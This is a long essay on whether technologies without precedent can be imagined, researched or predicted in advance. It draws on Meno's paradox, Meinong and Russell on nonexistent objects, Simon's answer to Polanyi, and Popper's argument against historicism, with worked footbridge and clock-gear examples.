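# Can anything new be thought of before it exists? How far people can imagine and study technologies without precedent

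## What the claim says

People who propose to study a technology that nobody has built yet often meet the objection that nobody can think of anything new before it exists, so nobody can research it either. Philosophers have argued over related ideas since Plato. Historians encounter the objection when they ask where inventions come from, and today it often comes up in arguments about whether anyone can work on the safety of AI systems that do not exist yet. If the objection is right, studying a technology early wastes money and effort, but if it is wrong, waiting until the technology exists is a choice that may have drawbacks.

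The everyday form of the objection is about where ideas come from. One participant in a forum thread, *We don't create we synthesize* (2018), held that everything we imagine is made from elements that already exist. Another replied that in that case nobody could ever have thought of anything new, yet mathematicians clearly do so all the time. Optimists about technology use the premise too. According to *The limits of technological potential*, a page on the teaching site Wikiversity, they often argue that earlier generations could not have envisaged electricity, nuclear power or a flight past Pluto, so nobody today should rule out a wild project just because they can't see how it would work. Since people use the same premise to argue against ruling anything out and against studying technologies early, it needs a precise definition.

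At least three different claims go under this one heading:

- The conception claim: nobody can think of a new thing before it exists.
- The research claim: nobody can usefully study a thing before it exists.
- The prediction claim: nobody can know in advance which new ideas or inventions will come.

Anyone who accepts the conception claim must also accept the research claim, since nobody can study what nobody can think of. The prediction claim can be true even if the other two are false. A person can imagine a hundred machines, usefully study a dozen of them, and have no idea which one somebody will build. A long list of failed forecasts is therefore evidence for the prediction claim but not for the conception claim, though people often use it to support the latter.

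The research claim is the one that affects funding, and its more careful defenders do not really make it depend on whether the technology exists yet. *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* is an essay by a sceptic about the near arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do). Its central example is a group of people in the 1890s who correctly fear that somebody will one day build bombs able to destroy a city, and who worry that one might go off by accident. They could do almost nothing about it, because they did not know whether such a bomb would run on gravity, ice or something stranger, and so could not even picture the accident. The essay estimates that by the late 1930s and the 1940s, people's ability to do something about the risk was "millions of times higher".

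Nuclear fission was discovered at the end of 1938 and nobody exploded a nuclear bomb until July 1945, so by the essay's own account useful study could begin before the bomb existed. The obstacle in the 1890s was that people did not know the underlying principle. The essay's conclusion is correspondingly mild. It holds that delay is rational for people who lack the knowledge to act and expect to gain it, and that in the meantime a few million dollars should go to open-ended investigation.

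Stronger versions of the claim appear in the same debate. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared work on controlling superhuman AI to making jet airliners safe before the turbojet existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of such systems, recall in *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* that people starting AI companies around 2015 told them nobody could solve the problem without AIs to study. Some sceptics say that six months of study once a technology has begun to spread would be worth more than five years of study beforehand. They accept that early study is possible and dispute only whether it is worth the effort.

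### From a wish to a tested bridge

The phrase "before it exists" covers several stages. People name a wish, describe a function, show that known physical law permits it, and design the thing before they build and test it. An ordinary footbridge goes through all of these steps.

The people of a village wish to cross a stream with dry feet. One of them turns the wish into a function: a deck ten metres long that holds up a crowd. Whether physical law permits such a deck is a matter of arithmetic. A beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load bends hardest in the middle, and the bending moment there is

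M = wL²/8

where w is the load on each metre and L is the span. Take 10 kilonewtons per metre, about what a dense crowd and a narrow deck weigh together. Then M is 10 × 10² / 8, or 125 kilonewton-metres. Ordinary structural steel begins to yield at about 250 newtons per square millimetre. Dividing the moment by that strength gives the section modulus that the beam needs, a number that depends only on the shape of its cross-section: 500 cubic centimetres. An engineer who doubles this for safety will find that a standard rolled beam about 40 centimetres deep is enough. Design then settles the footings, bolts and railings. At this point nobody has seen the bridge, and the villagers already know a good deal about it, including how it would fail.

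Engineers can calculate whether an unbuilt steel structure will hold a crowd because people have already measured how steel stretches and how much crowds weigh. The claim about research is partly right, since study needs contact with something real, but that can be a material, a component or a physical law. Designing a good aircraft wing did require building wings and testing them in a wind tunnel, because nobody had worked one out from pure theory. This is often cited in support of the claim, but the Wright brothers ran their tunnel tests in 1901, two years before their first powered aeroplane flew, so they were testing parts of a machine that did not yet exist.

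People cannot test a finished technology before it exists, and such tests are how they learn what their calculations left out. When the Millennium Bridge in London opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways under its first crowds. Its engineers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps, but not for the way people adjust their walk when a deck moves slightly from side to side, which pushes the deck further. The bridge closed within days and reopened in 2002 with dampers. Engineers had seen similar swaying on a few earlier bridges, so a better-read designer might have caught the problem on paper, but the designers found it only when crowds walked on the finished bridge.

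A reasoned description is an account of an unbuilt device that explains which known principles would make it work. The villagers have one as soon as their arithmetic shows that the beam would hold. Exploratory engineering does the same for devices far beyond present means, using known physical law to work out which are possible. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls for more of this work. The institute answers the objection that the future is too uncertain by setting a more modest goal. Showing that a plausible engineering path to a device exists, given enough resources, is easier than predicting when anyone will take it.

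People can still get the easier task wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* includes an argument by the Roman poet Lucretius about someone throwing a spear at the supposed edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge. If it stops, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and so must be infinite. The last step fails because a space can be finite and still have no edge, like the surface of a ball. Mathematicians found the mistake just by thinking harder about geometry.

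### New in degree, in combination, in principle

How far people can imagine and study a technology in advance also depends on what is new about it. A twelve-metre footbridge after a ten-metre one is new in degree, so the same formula applies with different numbers. Enough extra length, however, introduces effects that never occur in short bridges, such as oscillation in the wind.

Other things are new because they combine familiar parts in a new way. A philosopher answering a reader's question on AskPhilosophers quotes Descartes on painters who want to invent a siren or a satyr and "simply jumble up the limbs of different animals". Many inventions are new in this sense. The forum participant who traced every idea back to existing elements may well be right that the elements already existed, but it does not follow that the combination did, just as an English novel can be new even though it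 uses the same twenty-six letters as every other.

A device is new in principle when it works by an effect that no earlier device used. Roots of Progress, a website on the history of technology, gives the example of the telegraph, which inventors produced very soon after physicists had worked out the theory of electromagnetism. This category includes both space rockets, which use mechanics that Newton published in 1687, and nuclear bombs, which use physics that nobody knew in 1890. A careful thinker in 1890 could have reasoned about rockets but could only have hoped for or feared nuclear bombs. An unprecedented technology differs in kind, not only in degree, from everything before it, and whether people can reason about it in advance depends on whether anyone yet knows the law it works by.

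The same website also collects inventions that arrived late, such as the flying shuttle, a weaving device invented in 1733. The historian Anton Howes could find no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to inventing it at any earlier date. Cases like this give the conception claim some support, because they show that an invention can be delayed because nobody has thought of it. But the claim that people often fail to think of something is much weaker than the claim that they cannot.

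The French philosopher Henri Bergson, in *Le possible et le réel*, set a much stricter standard for novelty. In his view, a thing becomes possible only by becoming real. He argued that anyone who grants that the possibility came first reduces the new to a rearrangement of old elements, and must eventually admit that someone could calculate and foresee it. Applied to inventions, this standard would protect the conception claim from every counterexample, because anything people worked out in advance would not count as new. But the claim would then be no use to anyone deciding whether to start work on a bridge or a bomb.

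### The claim about hundreds of years

*Brain Preservation* (2012), a blog post on whether it makes sense to freeze one's brain at death, makes a more careful claim. It discusses the possibility that people in the future might scan such a brain in extreme detail and run the result on a computer. According to the post, this would require a thorough understanding of the brain, huge amounts of storage, extremely fast computers and very detailed scanning. If it is possible at all, the post adds, "it may be several hundred years away".

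When readers discussed the post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, one commenter objected to the number and claimed that nobody has ever conceived of a specific technology hundreds of years ahead with a meaningful understanding of the principles at work. The elixir of life doesn't count because it was a wish, not a specific technology. Mary Shelley's reanimated corpse doesn't count because she didn't have a meaningful understanding of how it would work. The claim still allows for long lead times, meaning the years between the first reasoned description of a device and the first working example. The commenter accepted a lead time of about 120 years for the motor car and kept the claim.

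In context, the claim is that "hundreds of years off" is a suspicious estimate for anything whose workings people already understand, because in the past they have either built such things sooner or found them unworkable. This is not an argument against thinking ahead. Another participant suggested as a reason that, over such a long period, engineers will almost certainly hit an unexpected obstacle, and the device they end up with will look so different from the original idea that later generations will consider the idea a failed prediction. For example, astronauts travelled to the moon by rocket rather than by the cannon Jules Verne imagined.

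A critic in the thread questioned the word "meaningful". The critic argued that the further back any technology is traced, the less people understood it, and that this change is gradual. Without a principled place to draw the line, the critic could not tell the claim from one that simply excludes any counterexample. The person who made the claim conceded that others would need more precise wording to see the difference, but reported having a solid idea of what the claim meant and being able to recognise a case that met it. That leaves a serious gap, since a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that its inventor did not truly understand it.

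### What evidence would count

The conception claim is universal, so a single dated, reasoned description of a device from before anybody had a working one would refute it. Wanting a device is not enough. People wanted to fly for thousands of years, but they had already seen birds do it. To save the claim, a defender would have to show for each alleged counterexample that a working example came earlier, or that the description was loose enough to fit almost anything. Experiments in which people try to imagine new things bear mostly on a weaker claim, that people tend to imagine things close to what they have already encountered.

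Refuting the research claim takes more than an early idea. It requires evidence that work done in advance proved useful, either because later builders used it or because the finished device behaved as researchers had calculated. Early studies would support the claim if builders discarded them because the real device worked differently, or if a few months with the device would have produced the same results anyway. Since the defensible version of the claim is about how much effort early research takes, refuting it also requires comparing that effort with what the same research would take once the device exists, and a list of successes does not provide that comparison.

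Individual successes are even weaker evidence about the prediction claim. When enough people guess, somebody guesses right. People then remember the ideas that came true and forget the rest, a bias called hindsight selection that makes most lists of prophetic inventors unreliable. Epoch AI concedes that it picked its examples to illustrate its point and that the record might look much worse if it included the failures. Testing the claim requires a set of forecasts written down beforehand, including the ones that turned out wrong. Discoveries made by people who were looking for something else would support the prediction claim, but would not be evidence for or against the conception claim.

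Testing the claim about hundreds of years would require defining a meaningful grasp of the principles before looking at the cases. A single device with a lead time of two centuries would then refute the claim. The absence of such a device is weaker support than it seems, because systematic research aimed at making new things is only about three hundred years old, and an idea first worked out properly in 1950 cannot have a lead time of two hundred years until 2150.

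## The argument that one cannot inquire into what does not exist, and its flaws

The research claim can look like a point of logic. If a machine does not exist, there is nothing there to study. In steps, the reasoning goes:

1. Research needs an object.
2. What does not exist is not an object.
3. A machine that nobody has built does not exist.
4. So nobody can do research on a machine that nobody has built.

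The argument says that research needs an object, and that something nonexistent, such as an unbuilt machine, cannot be one. It seems sound only if "object" means a topic in the first step and a physical thing that can be measured in the second, a mistake logicians call equivocation. Research does need a topic, but a topic need not exist. People can read about unicorns, for example. An unbuilt machine cannot be measured, but much research does without a physical object, since historians study the dead and mathematicians study numbers.

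In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet should be, and observers found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it does not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without it. If research required an existing object, Le Verrier's work on Neptune would count as research and his work on Vulcan would not, even though he did much the same calculations for both. Astronomers also gained knowledge from the search for Vulcan, because they learned that the planet was not there.

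### Thinking about what is not there

Philosophers have a more general version of the problem. Many hold that every thought, wish or fear is directed at something, yet people often think about things that do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006) gives the examples of the explorer Ponce de León searching for the fountain of youth and a person imagining a golden mountain.

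Franz Brentano and, later, Arthur Prior, John Searle and Tim Crane concluded that being directed at something, as thoughts are, is not a real relation. A real relation, such as sitting next to someone, requires both people to exist, but we can think of someone who does not exist. On this view, research can be about something that does not exist, so the argument fails at its first step if "object" means an existing thing.

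The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong kept the relation and widened the class of objects instead. In his theory every thought has an object, though some objects do not exist. The golden mountain, for example, is golden and is a mountain, but it does not exist. Bertrand Russell found a serious difficulty with this theory. Meinong allowed an object for every set of properties and counted existence as a property, so there must be an object that is golden, a mountain and existent. But no golden mountain exists. Meinong's theory is still controversial, but anyone who accepts it has to reject the argument's second step, that what does not exist is not an object.

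So both camps reject the argument, but at different steps. A defender would have to hold that thought is a real relation and that everything it relates to must exist. The defender would then have trouble explaining how anyone could search for a Fountain of Youth that does not exist, as Ponce de León is said to have done in Florida.

Russell's own treatment of such cases is probably the most useful for engineers. He replaced names with descriptions. "Vulcan does not exist" becomes "it is not the case that exactly one thing is a planet between Mercury and the sun". Every word in that sentence has a meaning whether or not the planet exists. Critics have pointed out that this method handles some sentences badly. For instance, "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true, but on Russell's analysis it implies that Zeus exists. Such criticisms matter less for unbuilt machines, because an engineer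 normally starts with a description and has no particular machine to name.

A description of a machine can exist before the machine does. An engineer can work out what follows from the description, find contradictions in it and check it against physical law. The description can't replace the machine in every respect, just as a drawing of a footbridge doesn't have the bridge's weight or rust as the bridge might. But an engineer can determine whether a beam of a certain depth would carry a crowd before any such beam exists, because the question is about any beam that fits the description.

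Grammar helps show where the argument is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, a person can want, look for, draw or imagine something that does not exist, but cannot stumble across it or photograph it. A person can also do any of the first four without having a particular thing in mind. In the philosopher W. V. Quine's example, someone who wants a sloop, a kind of sailing boat, may want only "relief from slooplessness" and not any particular sloop. By contrast, nobody can embrace a relative without embracing a particular one.

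"Research" includes activities that require an existing object, such as weighing, inspecting and crash-testing, and others that do not, such as designing, calculating and searching. Nobody can crash-test a car that does not exist, but people can design one without having a particular car in mind. Someone who says that research on an unbuilt machine is impossible is usually thinking of activities like crash-testing, and is right that those cannot be done until the machine exists.

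An unbuilt machine differs from Pegasus in that it may exist one day. Philosophers who discuss the future use sentences such as "the first female pope will be black". Prior suggested reading this as "it will be the case that the first female pope is black", which a speaker can assert without any such pope existing now. David Lewis found sentences that this reading gets wrong. It turns "There have been two kings named Charles" into the false claim that two such kings once existed at the same time. Research on unbuilt devices mostly avoids these difficulties because it makes conditional claims, such as "if someone built the village footbridge on this beam, the beam would hold". That can be true even if nobody builds the footbridge.

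### What else the argument would forbid

If the argument were sound, it would also rule out deliberate invention, because an inventor has to work out at least part of how a lock will operate before it exists. If nobody can study what does not exist, every lock, tunnel and vaccine must have come about by accident or by copying. People do make some things by accident, but engineers plan railway tunnels before digging them.

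A defender of the argument can reply that inventors study materials and parts that already exist. They do, but the defender then accepts that people can learn about an unbuilt machine by studying other things, which contradicts the original conclusion. The remaining disagreement is over how much they can learn.

If people could not inquire into what does not exist, they could not study much of the past either, including dinosaurs. Palaeontologists can study dinosaurs from their bones because research needs evidence about a thing, not the thing itself. For unbuilt machines, the evidence comes from physical laws and tests on materials. One weakness of this evidence is that a calculation covers only the question someone set it up to address, whereas a palaeontologist may dig up a feature that nobody thought to look for.

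Some people argue instead that studying a new technology early is pointless because nobody can foresee everything about it. This wrongly infers that nothing can be foreseen from the fact that not everything can. An engineer who has found nine of the ten ways a bridge can fail can prevent nine failures. Even if Karl Popper was right that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, an unpredictable discovery somewhere does not make every device unpredictable. Admittedly, the tenth failure might be the one that kills people, but the calculations are still worth doing, with caution when the bridge opens and perhaps a test with a small crowd.

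### Meno's paradox and the doubled square

An older argument, from Plato's dialogue the *Meno* (about 385 BC), reaches a similar conclusion but starts from ignorance instead of nonexistence. Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says he does not even know what virtue is, and invites Meno to define it. At one point Meno proposes that virtue is the capacity to acquire good things. When Socrates asks about people who acquire them unjustly, Meno adds that one must acquire them justly. But he has already said that justice is a part of virtue, so he is using a part of virtue to define the whole.

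Meno complains that Socrates has numbed him like a torpedo fish, a ray that gives electric shocks, and asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is. In the annotated translation from MIT OpenCourseWare, Meno adds, "Even if you stumbled right on it, how would you know"? Socrates restates this question as a dilemma in which nobody can seek either what he knows, because he already has it, or what he does not know, "for he would not even know what to seek".

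This dilemma applies whether or not the thing exists. If it were sound, a chemist could not find out whether the liquid in a beaker is an acid, and an engineer could not inspect a bridge that has stood for a century. It therefore can't support the view that research should wait until a technology exists, since research would be just as impossible afterwards.

According to course notes at the Wabash Center, the dilemma also equivocates on the phrase "you know what you're looking for", which can mean that you know the question or that you know the answer. Inquiry would be pointless for someone who already had the answer and impossible for someone who had no question. But most people who inquire into something have a question and no answer, so they have a reason to inquire and can do so by following a suitable procedure.

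The notes add that Plato still had a reason to take the puzzle seriously. Chemists have a standard procedure for finding out whether a liquid is an acid, but there may be no such procedure for finding out what justice is, and without one it is unclear how anyone would recognise the right answer. Fordham University's *Meno’s Paradox* gives the example of a person who has no idea what a chiliagon is, and so cannot tell whether "a polygon with a thousand angles" or "a polygon with a thousand and one angles" is the correct definition.

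Scholars disagree about how much ignorance Meno has in mind. On one reading, the problem arises only for someone whose mind is a complete blank on the subject, and a few true beliefs would be enough to escape it. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) raises the objection that when Socrates says early in the dialogue that he does "not know at all" what virtue is, he does not mean that his mind is a blank. Whichever reading of Plato is right, starting from a blank is the difficult case for anyone studying future technology. People in the 1890s who feared a city-destroying bomb were close to that position.

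Plato's answer is the theory of recollection. Socrates says he has heard from priests and priestesses that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is remembering. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains how this would deal with both halves of the dilemma. People have a reason to search because they have forgotten what they are looking for, but they can direct the search and recognise the answer because they once knew it.

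To demonstrate, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. In the translation on Perseids, an online collection of classical texts, the boy answers, "Clearly, Socrates, double." But a square with sides of four feet has an area of sixteen square feet. The boy tries three feet, which gives an area of nine, and is stuck.

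Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a large one with an area of sixteen square feet. He draws a diagonal across each small square so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square in half, so the tilted square consists of four halves of two square feet each, eight in all. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. The boy agrees, and Socrates concludes that the knowledge must already have been in the boy.

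That doesn't follow. The Wabash Center notes identify two doubtful assumptions, that Socrates did no teaching and that people can gain new knowledge only by being taught. But Socrates asks leading questions and brings up the diagonal himself. The boy could also have reached the answer by reasoning from things he already knew but had not put together. On this account, the demonstration shows at most that the boy was born with an ability to reason.

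The boy's mistakes show that he could check an answer before he had found the right one. He could tell that sides of four feet and three feet were wrong because he could work out each square's area and see that it was not eight square feet. The side he needed is √8 feet, about 2.83, which no fraction of whole numbers equals exactly, so he could have gone on naming fractions forever without reaching it. He had to find the length by construction, but he could still confirm it with the same check.

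Socrates admits that he is not entirely confident of the story about the soul, but he is willing to fight for the belief that people will be better, braver and less helpless if they think they ought to inquire. This attitude is sensible, though it doesn't help anyone predict which inquiries will succeed.

### Partial knowledge and hunches

Aristotle took up the dilemma at the start of his *Posterior Analytics* and solved it without appealing to past lives. He wrote that all learning by argument begins from something the learner already knows. A student may know that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, and then notice that a figure drawn in a semicircle is a triangle. Before noticing this, the student knew the figure's angle sum in one sense, because the general rule covered it, but not in another, because he was not yet aware that the figure was a triangle. He learns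 the sum by recognizing the figure as a triangle and applying the rule he already knew.

Aristotle also rejected some people's answer to the argument, which was that a person who claims to know that every pair is even knows it only of the pairs he has come across. He replied that nobody proves theorems about "every number which you know to be such". The proof covers every number, including those nobody has thought of.

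The same reasoning applies to the village footbridge. The formula for bending covers every beam supported and loaded in the same way, including beams that nobody has made, so an engineer who knows it already has partial knowledge of the bridge. The comparison with geometry is limited because engineers support their formulas with measurements rather than proofs, and the formulas may not hold for a new material or a much greater length. Partial knowledge also covers only the properties included in the rule, so an engineer can't use the bending formula to predict rust.

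Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought the dilemma showed that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which Aristotle's kind of answer leaves out. Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi gave the example of a cyclist who knows how to stay upright but can't explain how. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that if all knowledge were explicit, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. Because scientists do both, he concluded that they must have a tacit sense of something hidden and coherent, and that they follow a growing feeling of coherence until they find it.

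Polanyi's account may well describe how research feels, and he had reason to write in *Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules can account for how someone finds a good idea to start an inquiry. But his account does little to help anyone decide whether to fund early research. A scientist who follows a hunch that nobody can put into words may be right or may be fooling himself, and for a while an outsider cannot tell which.

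### Simon's answer and a clockmaker's problem

Polanyi's argument depends on his version of the dilemma, in which anyone who knows what he is looking for has no problem left to solve. The philosopher Michael Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argued that this version can be refuted without appealing to tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on artificial intelligence and the psychology of problem solving, responded in a short note, *Discussion* (1976). He thought that Bradie had refuted Polanyi with an example but hadn't explained why it worked. Simon's explanation is that people can have a test for a solution without having the solution.

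A clockmaker's problem shows how this works. The minute hand of a clock must turn twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. A common arrangement uses two pairs of gears. In each pair a small gear, the pinion, turns a larger one, the wheel, and the first wheel shares a side shaft with the second pinion. If the pinions have P₁ and P₂ teeth and the wheels have W₁ and W₂, the clock keeps time when

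(W₁/P₁) × (W₂/P₂) = 12

Both hands turn about the same axis, so both pairs of gears must span the same distance to the side shaft. If all the teeth are the same size, this means

P₁ + W₁ = P₂ + W₂

Suppose the clockmaker has three pinions, with 8, 10 and 12 teeth, and three wheels, with 28, 30 and 32 teeth. There are three ways to choose two pinions, three ways to choose two wheels, and two ways to match them up, which gives eighteen possible sets of gears. The clockmaker knows exactly what would count as a solution but does not yet know which set it is.

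Trying all eighteen would work, but there is a shorter way. The product of the two wheels must be twelve times the product of the two pinions. The largest wheel product available is 30 × 32, or 960, which is exactly what pinions of 8 and 10 need. The other two choices of pinions need 1,152 and 1,440. Pairing 8 with 30 and 10 with 32 gives totals of 38 and 42, so the gears would not fit on the shafts. Pairing 8 with 32 and 10 with 30 gives 40 both times, so the clockmaker has found the design before assembling anything.

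Real problems usually have far more than eighteen candidates. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, credits Simon with an early defence of the idea that discovery can be rational, as a form of problem solving that uses heuristics. Heuristics are rules of thumb that shorten a search, often without guaranteeing success.

People can even know precisely what they are looking for, and have a test for it, when it may not exist. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A computer can test whether a given even number is a counterexample by trying the possible pairs of primes. Computer searches have covered every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one.

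Polanyi's defenders can still reasonably object that somebody has to set the problem up. The clockmaker began with a test and a list of gears. A person who wants an unprecedented technology may have neither, and working out what to ask can be the hardest part of the research. Simon's answer doesn't explain where good questions come from, but it does refute the claim that people who know what they are looking for have nothing left to find. Polanyi needed that claim to show that only tacit knowledge makes inquiry possible.

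A test can also leave out something important. The clockmaker's two equations omit friction, so a clock that satisfies them may still stop after an hour. The designers of the Millennium Bridge had a good test for whether it would carry a crowd, but no adequate test for sideways swaying.

### What only the working thing can teach

With these repairs, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that some facts about a machine cannot be learned before it exists, because they can be learned only by observing it working. This version is valid, and there is good reason to think it applies to many technologies. Chemists know a drug's molecular structure and have tested it on cells and animals before they give it to patients. Even so, roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, many because they turn out to be unsafe or not effective enough.

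It is hard to show that a fact can be learned only by building the machine. A fact that surprised one team may have been available elsewhere, as the swaying was from earlier bridges. What people can learn without the machine also changes as they learn more about other things. A builder without a theory of beams has to put up a bridge to find out whether it will stand, but an engineer with the theory can calculate this beforehand.

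Anyone who uses the narrower argument to recommend waiting therefore has to say which facts cannot yet be known and why early work would be of little use without them.

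## Whether future inventions can be predicted

Even if people can study a machine before anyone builds it, they may be unable to predict which machines others will invent. The best-known argument for this claim comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could work out its next stages. Marx, for instance, expected capitalism to give way to socialism just as feudalism had given way to capitalism. Popper thought new knowledge could upset any such forecast. If nobody can predict new knowledge, nobody can predict the inventions that depend on it.

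### Popper's argument

Popper had developed the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In a preface of 1957 he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
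2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Popper considered the second step decisive. He supported it by saying that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

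McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. The example shows how new knowledge can make a forecast wrong, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted that knowledge. Malthus was partly answering the Marquis de Condorcet, who had predicted a few years earlier that people would get more food from the same land and choose to have fewer children, though he did not know how they would do either.

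McDonough also points out that Popper's first step is about human knowledge in general, while his second is only about scientific knowledge. McDonough raises this because the historian Oswald Spengler claimed an intuitive knowledge of the destiny of cultures, which Popper's argument does not address. The gap matters less for inventions. Some inventors relied on craft rather than science, but Popper's remark about today and tomorrow applies to both.

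Popper wrote that his argument left economists free to predict what would happen under stated conditions, and that it applied to history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence events. Admirers have sometimes claimed that it rules out more. The publisher Routledge quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan as saying that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the distinction behind this limit, which is between conditional predictions and prophecies. Most predictions in natural science are conditional and have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". A prophecy is unconditional and has the form "Y will take place". Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions, so they know that the conditions will be met. Popper thought that such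 systems are rare and that modern society is not one of them.

The engineer's calculation for the village footbridge is a conditional prediction. Someone who announces that the villagers will build the footbridge by spring is making a prophecy, which new knowledge could prove wrong, for example if a neighbour finds a dry path around the stream. Popper's argument doesn't support the research claim, because the calculation would be just as useful even if nobody could predict what the villagers will do.

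### A predictor that has to predict itself

Popper conceded that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a logical proof. He said he had worked one out separately, and it appeared in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. The proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Izolda Takács traces the idea to two papers Popper published in 1950 and reports that he derived it from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel.

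In outline, the argument is about when an answer becomes available. Suppose a machine starts on a problem at nine in the morning and will print the answer at five, and someone asks it to predict that answer exactly. If the machine can only get the answer by going through all the steps, it will not have it before five, which is too late for a prediction. If a quicker method gives it the answer at noon, it still did not have the answer at eleven.

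The machine can't avoid this by first describing itself completely, because making the description changes the state it has to describe. Popper compared this to the hero of Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, who spends a year writing his autobiography and gets no further than the first day of his life. Popper then applied the same reasoning to societies. Scientists can sometimes predict one another's results, but a group of scientists who exchange their findings is in effect a single predictor, so it cannot predict all of its own future findings.

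A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. If a machine reads a forecast of whether its lamp will be on or off and then does the opposite, the forecast will be wrong every time, even if every part of the machine works reliably. In McDonough's political example, capitalists could read Marx, learn where he thought their system would fail, and change their practices to prevent the revolution.

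A bystander who knows the wiring and has seen the forecast can easily predict what the lamp will do. The obstacle therefore applies only to self-prediction, and it does not depend on chance. McDonough attributes Popper's confidence in the second step to his belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too disorderly for long-range forecasts. But the proof about predictors was meant to hold even in a clockwork world, so someone who rejects that belief still has to answer the proof.

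Popper's proof rules out a complete forecast of future results, but it allows partial ones. Suppose the machine has to multiply two odd nine-digit numbers. Before it starts, it can work out that the product will be odd and have seventeen or eighteen digits, but it can't give all the digits without doing the multiplication. A person deciding what to study may need only a partial forecast of this kind.

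### What the critics dispute

David Gordon, a philosopher at the Mises Institute, argues in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* that Popper's second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean knowledge that people will have later but do not have now. This definition ensures that nobody has any of it now, but does not guarantee that there will be any. And if someone correctly predicts what scientists will accept in fifty years, what they predicted does not count as future knowledge under this definition.

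Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions, since a student may have learned all the answers.

Popper could reply that he only said "if" knowledge grows, and that experience shows it does. Gordon would not object, since he says he would bet that things nobody knows now will influence the course of history. But the conclusion would then depend partly on experience, so it would not be the strictly logical result that Popper announced. We also can't tell from the definition how much future knowledge is unpredictable, or in which fields. It might be a few details in metallurgy and nearly everything in some other field.

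Peter Urbach challenged the validity of Popper's arguments against historicism in 1978, and in 1993 Alexander Rosenberg examined the narrower question of how far scientific innovation limits what social scientists can predict. Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics in 2004, but also argued that Popper's own reasoning is based on a weak form of historicism. That view is understandable, because to say anything about the future, Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and shaping events, which is itself a forecast about the course of history.

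The second step has a further difficulty, because predicting that people will learn the answer to a question is different from knowing the answer. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect that it would reveal either a particle called the Higgs boson or something else that played the same role, but they did not know which. They found the Higgs boson in 2012. They had therefore used rational methods to predict that scientific knowledge would grow in a particular way, without already having that knowledge. Many inventions answer questions that nobody had asked, however, and this kind of prediction works only where someone has already framed the question and built an instrument to settle it.

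Gordon mentions but does not pursue a milder objection, that people can know the outline of a future discovery without knowing the details. Some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. A follower of Popper can say that the outline was therefore already known in 1900 and only the details were future knowledge. That is correct, but the outline is what a forecaster would want. Someone who knew in 1900 that moving pictures would one day arrive by wire or radio could have thought about who would control them.

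In 1898 the chemist William Crookes gave a fairly full outline of a future invention when he warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. He suggested doing it with electric arcs powered by waterfalls. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and factories later used his method to make fertiliser on a huge scale. Crookes was right about the need, the raw material and the product, but Haber's process replaced the electric arcs that industry had tried. Crookes's speech would probably have been a better guide for a government funding several kinds of nitrogen research than for an investor putting all his money into arcs.

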